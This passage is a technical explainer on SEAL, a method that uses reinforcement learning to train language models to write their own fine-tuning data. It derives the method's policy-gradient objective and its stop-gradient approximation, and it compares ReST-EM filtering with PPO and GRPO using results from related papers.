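# Reinforcement learning on self-edits scored by the updated model's performance

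## How a model is rewarded for writing its own training data

Reinforcement learning on self-edits trains a language model to write the material for its own further training. The model drafts some text, a short training run on that text changes a copy of the model, and the copy takes a test. The copy's result is the reward for writing the text. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced the method in June 2025 under the name SEAL, in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, and presented the paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They tried the method on two small open models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which leaves open how it would behave on the far larger models that companies now deploy.

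Self-edits are meant to address the fact that a finished model does not keep what people tell it. MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot something important and finds it gone at the start of the next conversation. A model can use a document in its prompt, but making the information last beyond that requires changing the model itself.

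### Weights, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples. An optimizer compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next and shifts the weights to make those tokens more probable. The learning rate sets the size of each shift, and an epoch is one pass through all the examples. After a few epochs, the model tends to produce text like the examples, but it may still fail to answer a question that puts the same content in other words. In SEAL's experiments, fine-tuning on a raw passage barely helped the model answer questions about it, which is why the wording of the training text matters.

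SEAL requires many small fine-tunes, and changing every weight each time would be wasteful. It instead uses low-rank adaptation, a technique from *LoRA* (2021) that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, LoRA keeps W fixed and computes with W + BA (up to a scaling factor), where B is 4,000 by 32, A is 32 by 4,000, and 32 is the rank. Training then adjusts 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Because W doesn't change, SEAL can also undo an update by deleting B and A.

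Test-time training is a short update to a model's weights just before it answers. The training data comes from the task itself, such as the few worked examples that accompany a puzzle, and the update is usually temporary.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation, without examples of the right output. Each action the policy takes receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes actions with high rewards more likely. When developers apply this to a language model, the model is the policy and the action is usually an answer to a question. In SEAL, the action is a self-edit, which is generated text that specifies how to update the model's weights. Reinforcement learning trains the edit policy, which is the model in its role as generator of self-edits.

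### The two loops

Each example in SEAL's training set pairs a context C, such as a passage of text, with an evaluation task τ, such as questions about the passage and their answers. The symbol θ denotes the model's current weights.

1. Draw a pair (C, τ) from the collection.
2. Show the model C, without τ, and sample a self-edit.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the self-edit. The copy now has weights θ′.
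4. Give the copy the evaluation task τ and collect its answers.
5. Compute the reward from those answers.
6. Use the reward and the self-edit to change θ, so that the edit policy becomes more likely to produce self-edits that score well.

Steps 3 and 4 are the inner loop: one fine-tune, one test. The outer loop is the reinforcement learning around it.

Step 6 updates θ, the weights from before the inner loop, and uses the fine-tuned copy θ′ only for its score. After scoring θ′, the algorithm discards it, along with whatever it learned about the passage. The lasting change is in how the model writes training text when given a passage. In the version the MIT group settled on, the model samples several self-edits for each context, and step 6 fine-tunes the original model to imitate the ones that scored well, a procedure called ReST-EM. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the passage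 with a high-scoring self-edit. The weights may absorb some of the passage's content, since it appears in the text, but storing it is not the purpose of the step.

Popular accounts differ on whether the model keeps the inner update. MIT News described a model that quizzes itself on several study sheets and then memorizes the best one. VentureBeat called the inner update small and temporary, which is closer to the algorithm. Memorization happens after training, when someone wants the model to absorb a new document. This requires only steps 2 and 3, with no questions. The trained model writes a self-edit, a fine-tune applies it, and the user keeps the result. Zweiger and colleagues mean this when they refer to persistent weight updates. Most of their tests, though, measure one update at a time, each from the same starting weights, so knowledge from different passages does not accumulate.

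### One passage, start to finish

The passages in SEAL's main experiment come from SQuAD, a dataset of short texts with questions and reference answers. Zweiger and colleagues chose it because the 7-billion-parameter model can understand these texts when they are in its prompt but cannot reliably answer the questions without them. This choice separates the difficulty of storing a fact from the difficulty of understanding it.

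Zweiger and colleagues illustrate the loop with a passage on the Apollo program that describes resistance to the plan even after NASA had agreed on it internally. They prompt the model to list the passage's implications, direct or indirect. One item on the resulting list is that President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, opposed the program. This is closer to a restatement than an inference, but the model's lists contain both, and the method accepts both.

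A script splits the list at its line breaks, making each implication a short training document. A copy of the model is then fine-tuned with LoRA on these documents and the passage. The group found that the best settings were a rank of 32, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten epochs, with one document per step. These settings are aggressive, and the copy trains on the same few sentences repeatedly. This suits a model that has to remember a single page for a single test, but it would be a poor way to train one meant for general use.

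The copy is then tested without the passage. It receives only a question (which of Kennedy's advisers opposed crewed flights?) and an instruction to answer directly and concisely. Its answer, "Jerome Wiesner", counts as correct. The group used GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, to compare each answer with the reference answer and return a yes or a no. A passage has about five questions, so the score from a single run can only change in steps of roughly 20 percentage points.

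The model has also written four other lists for the same passage, and each has been used to fine-tune separate copies of the model, which were then tested. The outer loop trains the model to imitate the list with the best average score over three runs. By then, the copies that could name Wiesner have been discarded.

The model writes its list without seeing the questions. If it could see them, the easiest way to get a high reward would be to write down the answers. Because it can't, it has to cover whatever a reader might plausibly ask, and the outer loop can only reward writing habits that help across many different passages.

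### Writing text and choosing settings

The same algorithm can train a different kind of self-edit. SEAL's second experiment uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver must infer the rule that connects a few pairs of input and output grids and apply it to a new grid. Here the model fills in a short form that configures a round of test-time training, instead of writing training text.

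The form that the model fills in has four true-or-false switches for creating more examples. They turn on ready-made functions that rotate, flip, transpose or resize the grids, or chain and repeat such changes. Another entry sets whether the training loss covers every token of an example or only the output grid, and the last two set the learning rate and the number of epochs. In one form that Zweiger and colleagues print, only the basic augmentations are on, the loss covers all tokens, the learning rate is 0.00001 and training lasts three epochs. A copy of the model is fine-tuned with these settings and then attempts the held-out grid. The reward is 1 if its grid is correct and 0 otherwise.

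The action space is far smaller in the puzzle experiment than in the passage experiment. The switches and the loss option allow 32 combinations, plus two numbers, whereas a list of implications can be almost any text. Success in the puzzle experiment is evidence that the loop can find good settings, but only the passage experiment tests whether it can improve prose.

The SEAL paper's abstract says that self-edits may restructure information, specify training settings or call tools. In each experiment, the model handled either the training text or the training settings. For the passages, it wrote the text, while people searched by hand for the learning rate and number of epochs. For the puzzles, it chose the settings, and fixed functions generated the data. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, defines a self-edit much more broadly, as any executable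 procedure by which a system modifies itself to do better at a task later. That could include code that gathers new data or rebuilds the software around the model. The follow-up treats both SEAL and itself as narrow cases of this definition, in which a self-edit can supply only training data and training settings, and a fixed update rule applies them.

### What this reward measures

A self-edit is training data that a model writes for itself, and its reward depends on how well the model performs after training on it. Reinforcement learning for language models usually scores the model's text directly instead. For a math problem, a few lines of code can compare the final answer with the known one. For helpfulness, a second network trained on human preferences can rate the reply in one pass.

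A judge could instead rate each self-edit for accuracy, coverage or style, which would take far less time than the 30 to 45 seconds SEAL spends scoring one. But the text a judge prefers may not be the best training material. For example, one list drawn from the Apollo passage might sum up the political conflict in three elegant sentences, while another restates ten facts in flat prose and repeats the names each time. A human editor would probably prefer the first, but SEAL rewards the second if copies of the model trained on it answer more questions, even if no one can explain why.

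Zweiger and colleagues also argue that methods in which a model grades its own outputs are limited by the model's current ability to evaluate, and they regard learning from external data as the stronger route. The argument holds for SQuAD, but largely because people wrote the questions and answers. The reward can't be computed without questions for each passage, which the group names as a limitation because most text doesn't come with them. They suggest having the model write its own questions while it can still see the passage. That would remove the need for labeled data but would also bring back some of the dependence on the model's own judgment.

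The reward also doesn't measure anything the test leaves out, and no other step in the loop checks whether the self-edit is true. A false statement doesn't lower the reward if no question touches on it, and fine-tuning will train the copy on that statement just as hard as on the true ones.

### Where the method came from

Earlier work on the same problem included such a check. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) observed that a model may fail to state how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, yet work it out when the prompt gives his birth and death dates. Their method prompts a model for statements that follow from a seed document and statements that contradict it. The same model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The procedure then selects the most probable logically consistent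 assignment of true and false, and fine-tunes the model on the statements labeled true. When the seed document is new information from a trusted source, the procedure treats it as true and discards any statements inconsistent with it.

The consistency step seems to have helped. On CREAK, a dataset of claims to classify as true or false, Akyürek and colleagues reached 83.5 percent accuracy with it and 77.5 percent without it, using no labeled data. Each figure has a margin of about 3 points. SEAL kept the request for implications but dropped the consistency step. It instead trains the model to write the implications, while deductive closure training relies on prompting alone for this.

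SEAL's puzzle experiment builds on *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), which shares several authors with SEAL. That paper supplied the augmentation functions and the test-time training procedure, but used one hand-picked configuration for all puzzles. In SEAL, the model chooses the configuration.

Meta-learning nests one learning process inside another, training a system so that it learns better later. Zweiger and colleagues cite work on it going back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's in 1987. The most closely related work they name is a 2023 method by Nathan Hu and colleagues, in which a small auxiliary model learns how much weight each token of a document should carry during fine-tuning.

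SEAL added a way to do this through ordinary text generation, without an auxiliary network. The model writes its update as text or as training settings, a copy is fine-tuned accordingly, and the copy's measured performance is used to train the model that wrote the update. One comparison in the paper isolates the effect of that training. Copies fine-tuned on implications written by the 7-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning answered 39.7 percent of the SQuAD questions correctly, and this rose to 47.0 percent after two rounds of reinforcement learning.

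## The training objective and the approximation it needs

SEAL trains the edit policy toward a target that fits on one line. Zweiger and colleagues write it as a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

    L(θ_t) = −E_(C,τ)~D [ E_SE~p(·|C; θ_t) [ r(SE, τ, θ_t) ] ]

θ_t is the model's weights in the current round, t, of the outer loop. D is the collection of contexts C with their evaluation tasks τ. SE is a self-edit, and p(·|C; θ_t) is the model's probability distribution over texts it might write when its prompt contains C. E is an average over the variables in its subscript, and r is the reward. The minus sign makes a higher average reward give a lower loss.

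The weights appear twice in this formula because they determine which self-edits the model writes and are also the starting point of the fine-tune that produces the score. The reward r(SE, τ, θ) is the result on τ of a copy of the model with weights θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT is the supervised fine-tuning run. In reinforcement learning for language models, the weights normally affect only what the model writes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, a method for training models that grade other models' text, note that the usual derivation assumes a reward that does not explicitly depend on the policy's weights, but SEAL's reward does.

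### The same text can earn different rewards

Suppose an early version of the model can answer one of five questions about the Apollo passage, and four after training on a certain list. A later version can already answer those four, and training on the list doesn't improve its score. If the reward is 1 when a self-edit improves the score and 0 otherwise, the same list gets 1 with the early version and 0 with the later one. Even two versions that start with the same low score can score differently after the same ten epochs, because every training step depends on the weights it starts from. By contrast, a program that checks the answer to a math problem gives the same answer the same reward whichever version wrote it.

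In reinforcement learning, the state is everything that affects the outcome of an action. For SEAL, the state is (C, θ), the context and the model's current weights. The policy's prompt contains only C, because the model's 7 billion weights would not fit in it.

Earlier work on automated teaching faced the same difficulty. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) used a teacher program to choose practice tasks for a student neural network. It treated the student's weights as a hidden state and let the teacher see only test scores. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) describes the weights as too large and unstructured to be a useful input, and gives the teacher a summary of the student's behavior instead. SEAL's writer gets neither scores nor a summary. It shares its weights with the learner, but its prompt doesn't indicate which facts the model lacks.

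This makes old data hard to reuse. A record from an earlier round holds a context, a self-edit and a score, and both the self-edit and the score came from an earlier model. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that samples from a past policy bias the gradient estimate. A common correction scales each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. This ratio doesn't correct the score, which was measured after fine-tuning from different weights and can only be replaced by running the inner loop again.

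SEAL therefore samples new self-edits in each round and scores them on copies of the current model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* does the same, with 750 self-edits per round.

The word "current" is only approximately accurate. At the end of a round on the passages, Zweiger and colleagues fine-tune the model on 50 selected self-edits, in batches of ten, for two epochs. This takes ten optimizer steps, and after the first, the model differs slightly from the one that produced the scores. In the puzzle experiment, training makes eight passes over a batch that was scored once. The mismatch is much smaller than it would be if they reused data from earlier rounds, but the gradient formula below strictly applies only to the first step.

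### Deriving the update

Take a single context and let J(θ) be the average reward over every self-edit the model could write for it:

    J(θ) = Σ_SE p(SE|C; θ) · r(SE, τ, θ)

Training needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which gives the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest. Both factors in the sum depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

    ∇J = Σ_SE [ r · ∇p + p · ∇r ]

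No computer can add this up over all possible texts. But ∇p equals p · ∇log p, and substituting that turns the sum into an average over texts that the model itself writes:

    ∇J = E_SE~p(·|C; θ) [ r · ∇log p(SE|C; θ) + ∇r(SE, τ, θ) ]

Zhang and colleagues state the same two-part gradient for their grading model. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) likewise adds ∇r to its general-purpose algorithm for cases where the reward depends on the policy's parameters.

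The part with ∇log p changes what the model writes, making high-scoring texts more likely. It is easy to compute, because it needs only the score as a number and the gradient of the text's log-probability. Zweiger and colleagues keep this part and drop ∇r, which amounts to treating each reward as a constant. Programmers call this a stop-gradient. For N contexts with M self-edits each, the estimate becomes:

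    ∇L ≈ −(1/NM) Σ_i Σ_j r_ij · ∇log p(SE_ij|C_i; θ)

Here SE_ij is the j-th self-edit for context C_i, and r_ij is its reward. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses the average over a random sample to approximate the average over all possibilities. Each round samples five self-edits for each of 50 passages, for a total of 250 texts. Since the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, every token in a self-edit shares the same r_ij. In a successful Apollo list, the line that names Wiesner gets the same credit as a useless line.

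The derivation works for any numerical reward, including the fraction of questions answered correctly; SEAL's yes-or-no reward is a special case. If two lists for one passage score 0.8 and 0.4, the formula raises the probability of both, giving the first twice the weight. Algorithms often subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise. Zhang and colleagues use the average reward of the other samples, which would turn these two scores into +0.4 and −0.4. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged because probabilities sum to one, so ∇log p averages to zero over the model's own samples.

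### What the dropped term would measure

The term ∇r measures how the post-update score would change if the self-edit stayed the same but the fine-tune began from slightly different weights. The starting weights affect the score because they contain what the model already knows about the passage and affect how well it learns from a given kind of text. Following ∇r would make the model better at learning from self-edits, but SEAL drops this term and keeps the one that makes the model better at writing them.

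Zweiger and colleagues leave the term out because their reward isn't differentiable. A count of correct answers changes in jumps, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. The starting weights still affect the reward, though. If the copy samples its answers at random, its average score varies smoothly with the weights, and ∇r is meaningful for that average. Computing it would still require tracing the effect of each starting weight through the whole fine-tune.

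Methods with a differentiable test can do some of this. In *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis*, Kaya and Rui (2026) write their objective explicitly as a function of the updated weights, which depend on the starting weights, and differentiate the test loss through two steps of fine-tuning. However, they use the resulting gradients to train a scorer and to reward individual training examples. Their generator then learns from those rewards with a policy gradient much like SEAL's, plus a separate term for solving the task.

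The damage a stop-gradient does depends on the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) studied a penalty that keeps a model close to its original version during reinforcement learning. The penalty depends on the current weights, so its gradient has the same two parts. The paper compared two standard estimators of the penalty, K1 and K3, which agree on average. When K1 is put in the reward with a stop-gradient, the missing term averages to zero, so the update is still correct on average. When K3 is used the same way, the missing term does not average to zero, and training collapsed in experiments that fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on math problems. Bias may not fully explain the collapse, because K3 also gave noisier gradients in a small test case, and another biased arrangement of K3 trained stably. For SEAL, no similar identity makes ∇r average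 to zero.

Performative reinforcement learning theory deals with policies that alter their own rewards. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) analyzes a learner that repeatedly optimizes against the conditions its latest policy has created. Under certain assumptions, the learner settles on a stable policy, meaning one that is the best response to the conditions it creates. But *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) points out that a stable policy can remain a fixed distance from the best one.

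A toy example with invented numbers shows how that could happen to a self-editing model. The model writes lists in style A with probability p and in style B otherwise. The same weights write the lists and learn from them, so p can also affect how well the model learns. Suppose a copy of the model scores 0.8 − 0.2p after training on an A list and 0.9 − 0.4p after training on a B list. At p = 0.8, A lists score 0.64 and B lists 0.58. An update that treats these scores as constants raises p, and repeated updates keep raising it until the model writes only A lists. The average score meanwhile falls from 0.628 to 0.60, whereas a model that wrote only B lists would score 0.90. Each update favors the style that scores better at the current p, but doesn't account for the drop in both scores as p rises.

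In SEAL's passage experiment, accuracy rose after each of the two rounds, so leaving out part of the gradient evidently didn't prevent improvement. The results don't show how much the full gradient would have added.

Chen and Huang estimate the full gradient by comparing the performance of slightly different policies, so they don't need to differentiate the reward. For SEAL, this would require slightly changing the starting weights many times and repeating the inner loop after each change. Their guarantee of reaching the best policy assumes that rewards change smoothly with the policy and that a regularizer, an added term that steadies the optimization, outweighs that change. Nobody has established either condition for a language model that fine-tunes itself.

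Removing the dependence would be simpler. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, train a generator to write data for a separate target model, which they reset after each training run, so a dataset's score doesn't depend on the generator's weights. The SEAL paper mentions a similar split between teacher and student as a possible extension. However, the student would also have to be reset each time, or its changing weights would again make old scores out of date.

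### One update, one test

Even with an exact gradient, SEAL's objective would measure only how one update performs on one test. A self-edit would earn full reward if the copy it produced answered all five Apollo questions, even if that copy had forgotten most of what it knew about chemistry. Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that they do not optimize for retention, and suggest penalizing drops in performance on earlier tasks.

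In one version of Matiisen and colleagues' setup, the teacher's reward at each step is the total change in the student's scores across all tasks, including older ones. If the student gains ten points on one task and loses fifteen on another, the reward is minus five. When these rewards are added up over a training run, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the student's overall improvement from start to finish. SEAL's inner loop ends after one update, so it has no such sum and does not penalize a self-edit that makes the next passage harder for the copy to learn.

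A self-edit also earns no reward for making the copy a better editor. The outer loop improves the model's editing, but the fine-tuned copy never writes a self-edit of its own. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) had each edited model write the next edit, over five generations. It merged an edit only if the resulting model scored higher on a hidden set of problems than the model that wrote the edit. Four accepted edits raised a 27-billion-parameter model from 73.95 to 76.45 percent on that set. On test problems not used for selection, the gain was 1.45 points. The edited models could therefore still write useful edits, but this doesn't show that they had become better at it, since the original model might have found the same improvements.

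Short horizons have caused problems elsewhere in meta-learning. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) tuned learning rates by looking a limited number of steps ahead. Even with a 100-step horizon, the resulting rates were several orders of magnitude too small for full training. *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) adds that researchers have seen this bias mainly with settings such as the learning rate, and that several studies of other learned quantities found no significant bias.

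SEAL's puzzle experiment does choose a learning rate, but the short horizon is appropriate there because the update only has to solve one puzzle and can then be thrown away. The short horizon suits the passage experiment less well, since that experiment's stated purpose is lasting knowledge. A single test does not penalize its aggressive settings, so the error could well be the opposite of the one Wu and colleagues found.

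The derivation shows that, with the rewards held constant, SEAL's estimator points on average in the direction that raises the expected reward at the current weights. It does not bound the size of ∇r, so it cannot guarantee that this direction also improves the objective as written. Thrush and colleagues prove an error bound for their own method, but for a different approximation, that of scoring examples one at a time. For SEAL, researchers could at least measure how strongly the reward depends on the model's version by rescoring the 250 self-edits from the first round on copies of the model from after the second round and checking how much the scores and their ranking change.

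## Filtered imitation compared with policy gradients

The gradient estimate derived above needs a reward for each sampled self-edit, and post-update scores can be turned into rewards in several ways. SEAL uses ReST-EM, a form of filtered behavior cloning, which trains the model to imitate only the self-edits that score well. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO also use the low-scoring ones, by making them less likely. Zweiger and colleagues tried both approaches before choosing filtering.

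### The two steps of ReST-EM

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) introduces ReST-EM, a method for math and programming problems whose answers a program can check. In each round, the current model writes 32 solutions to each math problem or 64 to each programming problem, and the checker scores each solution 1 or 0. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce the solutions that scored 1, and the fine-tuned model writes the solutions for the next round.

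EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between choosing a target distribution and fitting a model to it. Let p_t(y|x) be the probability that the model in round t writes text y for prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward. The two steps are:

    E-step:  q(y|x) ∝ r(x, y) · p_t(y|x)
    M-step:  θ_(t+1) = argmax_θ E_y~q [ log p(y|x; θ) ]

When rewards are either 0 or 1, the target q is the model's own distribution with the failures removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Sampling from the model and discarding the failures therefore produces samples from q, and fine-tuning on those samples approximates the M-step.

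Singh and colleagues show that alternating the exact steps never decreases a lower bound on the log-probability of success. Their proof requires each text to have the same reward in every round, but SEAL's rewards change as the model changes, so the guarantee doesn't apply to SEAL.

ReST-EM also separates sampling from training by collecting a whole round of samples from one fixed model before training on them. An ordinary policy-gradient method repeatedly updates the model and samples from the new version, which Singh and colleagues considered too computationally demanding for very large models. Sampling in rounds is convenient for SEAL, where scoring a sample requires a fine-tune, because all the inner loops in a round start from the same weights and can run independently.

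In the original method, Singh and colleagues restart each improve step from the base model, so only the training data carries over between rounds. SEAL's published algorithm instead continues from the current weights. In a programming experiment, restarting did about as well on the training task as continuing from the previous round's model, and substantially better on a different programming test. Any drift caused by continuing could matter more than usual in SEAL, because its inner loop also starts from the current weights.

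More rounds did not always help in the original experiments. On a programming dataset with 2,342 training problems, test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising, and Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting. With 7,500 math problems, three rounds reached 41.9 percent, compared with 40.3 percent for a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, so resampling from the improved model gave a small gain beyond that from the extra data. By comparison, SEAL uses only 50 passages per round.

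### Why imitating successes is a policy-gradient step

With SEAL's yes-or-no reward, the estimator multiplies every self-edit that fails to improve the model's score by zero, so it drops out:

    ∇L ≈ −(1/NM) Σ_kept ∇log p(SE|C; θ)

Now suppose that K self-edits remain and the model is to imitate them. The usual fine-tuning loss is the average negative log-probability of the kept texts, and its gradient is:

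    ∇L_SFT = −(1/K) Σ_kept ∇log p(SE|C; θ)

The two gradients differ only by the factor K/NM, so they point in the same direction. Imitating the successful self-edits is therefore a policy-gradient step on the binary reward, given the approximation that each reward is constant. Zweiger and colleagues use this argument to justify optimizing their objective with ReST-EM.

For the first step, discarding the failures produces the same update on average as scoring successes +0.5 and failures −0.5, because subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Making successful texts more likely already makes the others less likely. With only a handful of samples per passage, though, the two methods can produce quite different updates.

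The equivalence holds strictly only for the first optimizer step, and only up to the factor K/NM, the fraction of self-edits that succeed. If only 2 of 250 self-edits succeed, this factor makes the policy gradient small. The fine-tuning loss averages over just those two texts, so its gradient doesn't shrink with the success rate.

### SEAL's two filters

SEAL's two experiments use different filters. For the abstract puzzles, the model writes 15 configurations for each of 11 training puzzles, 165 in total. Zweiger and colleagues keep every configuration that leads to a correct grid in 375 training steps or fewer. The limit is meant to encourage updates that take little compute.

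A puzzle with many successes contributes more examples than a puzzle with one. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) identifies this as a general weakness of drawing the same number of samples for every prompt, since easy prompts supply a disproportionate share of the accepted samples. Singh and colleagues limited the effect by keeping at most ten solutions per problem. Zweiger and colleagues describe no such cap, so one puzzle could supply up to 15 examples and another none.

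For each of the 50 passages, training keeps only the best of the five self-edits. Each passage therefore contributes one example, so easy passages can't dominate the training data. This resembles RAFT, which Singh and colleagues describe as taking the highest-scoring sample for each prompt.

Best-of-five selection rewards a list for its rank among the model's other attempts. Ignoring ties, a list that scores higher than 90 percent of what the model writes for a passage has a 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, chance of outscoring four random others, while a list of median quality has a 6 percent chance. The margin doesn't matter, so a passage on which the lists score between 0.1 and 0.9 counts for as much as one on which they differ by a single answer.

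The published procedure also sets no minimum gain for a passage, so if all five lists made the copy worse, the least harmful would still become a training example. This is probably uncommon, since fine-tuning on the untrained model's lists raised accuracy on average, but the possibility means that the passage filter doesn't quite implement the binary reward in the paper's formula. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* used a stricter rule for the instructions its model wrote for itself. It considered only those that produced a gain and kept the top two per passage to try to preserve more variety.

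### How PPO and GRPO use the scores

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) replaces the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how much better an output did than expected. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the expected reward. If the critic predicts 0.4 and the output scores 0.6, the advantage is +0.2 and training makes the output more likely. If the output scores 0.2, training makes it less likely.

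PPO usually takes several optimizer steps on each batch of samples. It corrects for the model's changes along the way with the new-to-old probability ratio described earlier, here calculated for each token and called s. The contribution of a token with advantage A is:

    min( s · A, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Clipping keeps one batch from changing the model too much. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good output stops adding to the update once it has become 20 percent more likely, and a token in a bad output stops once it has become 20 percent less likely.

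For self-edits, the critic would have a hard job. It would have to look at a passage and a partly written list and predict how many questions a copy of the model would answer after training on the finished list. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without a critic. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, give the advantage of output i as:

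    A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n) ) / std(r_1, …, r_n)

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, then applies PPO's probability ratio and clipping. SEAL already samples five self-edits per passage, so it has the group of samples that GRPO needs.

### Four self-edits compared

Suppose the model answers 40 percent of the questions about a passage correctly before any update. It writes four self-edits, and the copies trained on them score 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean score is 0.4. The squared deviations are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0.04, which average to 0.02, so the population standard deviation is about 0.141.

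| Post-update score | Keep every success | Keep the single best | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | imitate | imitate | +1.41 |
| 0.4 | discard | discard | 0 |
| 0.4 | discard | discard | 0 |
| 0.2 | discard | discard | −1.41 |

Both filters keep only the first self-edit. GRPO also raises the probability of the first, but it lowers the probability of the last with equal weight. If these two self-edits share a useful line, such as the one naming Jerome Wiesner in the Apollo example, GRPO's two updates partly cancel on that line, while the filters only make it more likely.

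The first filter's choices depend on the model's starting score. If the model had answered only 10 percent of the questions correctly beforehand, the filter would keep all four self-edits, including the one that scored 0.2. If it had started at 70 percent, the filter would keep none. Neither change would affect the best-of-group filter or GRPO, because they compare self-edits only with one another.

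A drawback of GRPO's division by the standard deviation is that it can give small differences in score as much weight as large ones. With five questions and three runs, each score rests on 15 answers, so the scores in the table correspond to 9, 6, 6 and 3 correct. If the copies had instead got 7, 6, 6 and 5 right, the advantages would still be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, even though a difference of one answer in fifteen could easily be luck. If all four had the same score, GRPO would get no gradient from the passage, while the best-of-group filter would still imitate one of them.

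### What comparisons on other tasks found

Xiong and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 860,000 math problems, rewarding correct final answers. In each iteration, their filtered method, RAFT, sampled solutions from the current model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. RAFT++ added PPO's ratio and clipping. They also ran a version with clipping of Reinforce, a basic policy gradient method with no critic or group comparison. The figures are average accuracies, in percent, on three math tests.

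| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models, so training on failures added little to the final result. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but its outputs quickly became less varied, its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues think failed samples help by keeping the model exploring. When they loosened the clipping so that unlikely tokens could gain probability more easily, the outputs stayed more varied and RAFT++ did better late in training.

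Repeated filtering narrows what a model writes. Suppose a model uses two styles equally often, and its self-edits succeed 60 percent of the time in the first style and 30 percent in the second. Exact imitation of the successes would make the first style twice as common as the second after one round, four times after two and eight times after three. If the second style works better for some rare kind of passage, the model may have nearly stopped using it before such a passage comes up. A policy gradient also favors the more successful style in the long run, so the two methods differ partly in speed.

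GRPO did much better in a smaller and more recent test. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve synthetic counting problems, using at most 100 training prompts. The filtered method sampled 192 solutions per prompt from the original model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them. Chaudhry tuned its settings over 27 training runs, but used one existing recipe for GRPO. GRPO still scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher on 300 test problems, depending on the prompt set, and most of its gain over the original model came from the hard problems. The filtered method's training examples were mostly solutions to easy problems. On the set of mixed difficulty, hard prompts supplied only 595 of 7,961 examples.

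Chaudhry also ran three rounds of filtering, with new samples from the current model each time, which is closer to SEAL's procedure. This narrowed the largest gap from 10.9 points to 7.7. The 3.2-point reduction is only a little more than the variation of up to 2.3 points from re-evaluating the same model on a different machine. The remaining gap can't be attributed to learning from failures alone, because GRPO also collected new samples 300 times instead of three, used a larger learning rate and had more samples in total.

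The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the math experiments, filtered imitation had a huge supply of problems and constantly drew new samples, while in the counting experiments it trained repeatedly on old samples from a small set of prompts. SEAL, with 50 passages and two rounds, is closer to the counting experiments. If the same pattern held for self-edits, filtered imitation would miss a good part of the possible improvement.

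But in both comparisons the reward is for a correct answer, not for performance after an update. SEAL's reward is noisier and depends on the current weights, so GRPO's advantage on counting problems isn't good evidence that it would do better on self-edits.

### The instability that SEAL's developers reported

Zweiger and colleagues tried GRPO and PPO, but report in one sentence that training was unstable and that they used ReST-EM instead. The paper includes no training curves or settings for these attempts, and doesn't specify whether they involved the passages, the puzzles or both. "Unstable" could mean that accuracy collapsed, fluctuated or varied widely between runs by the end of training. The warning is useful because it comes from the people who built the system, but it doesn't include enough detail to reproduce the failure.

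Several features of SEAL could explain it. These explanations are inferences, since the experiments that bear on them used other rewards.

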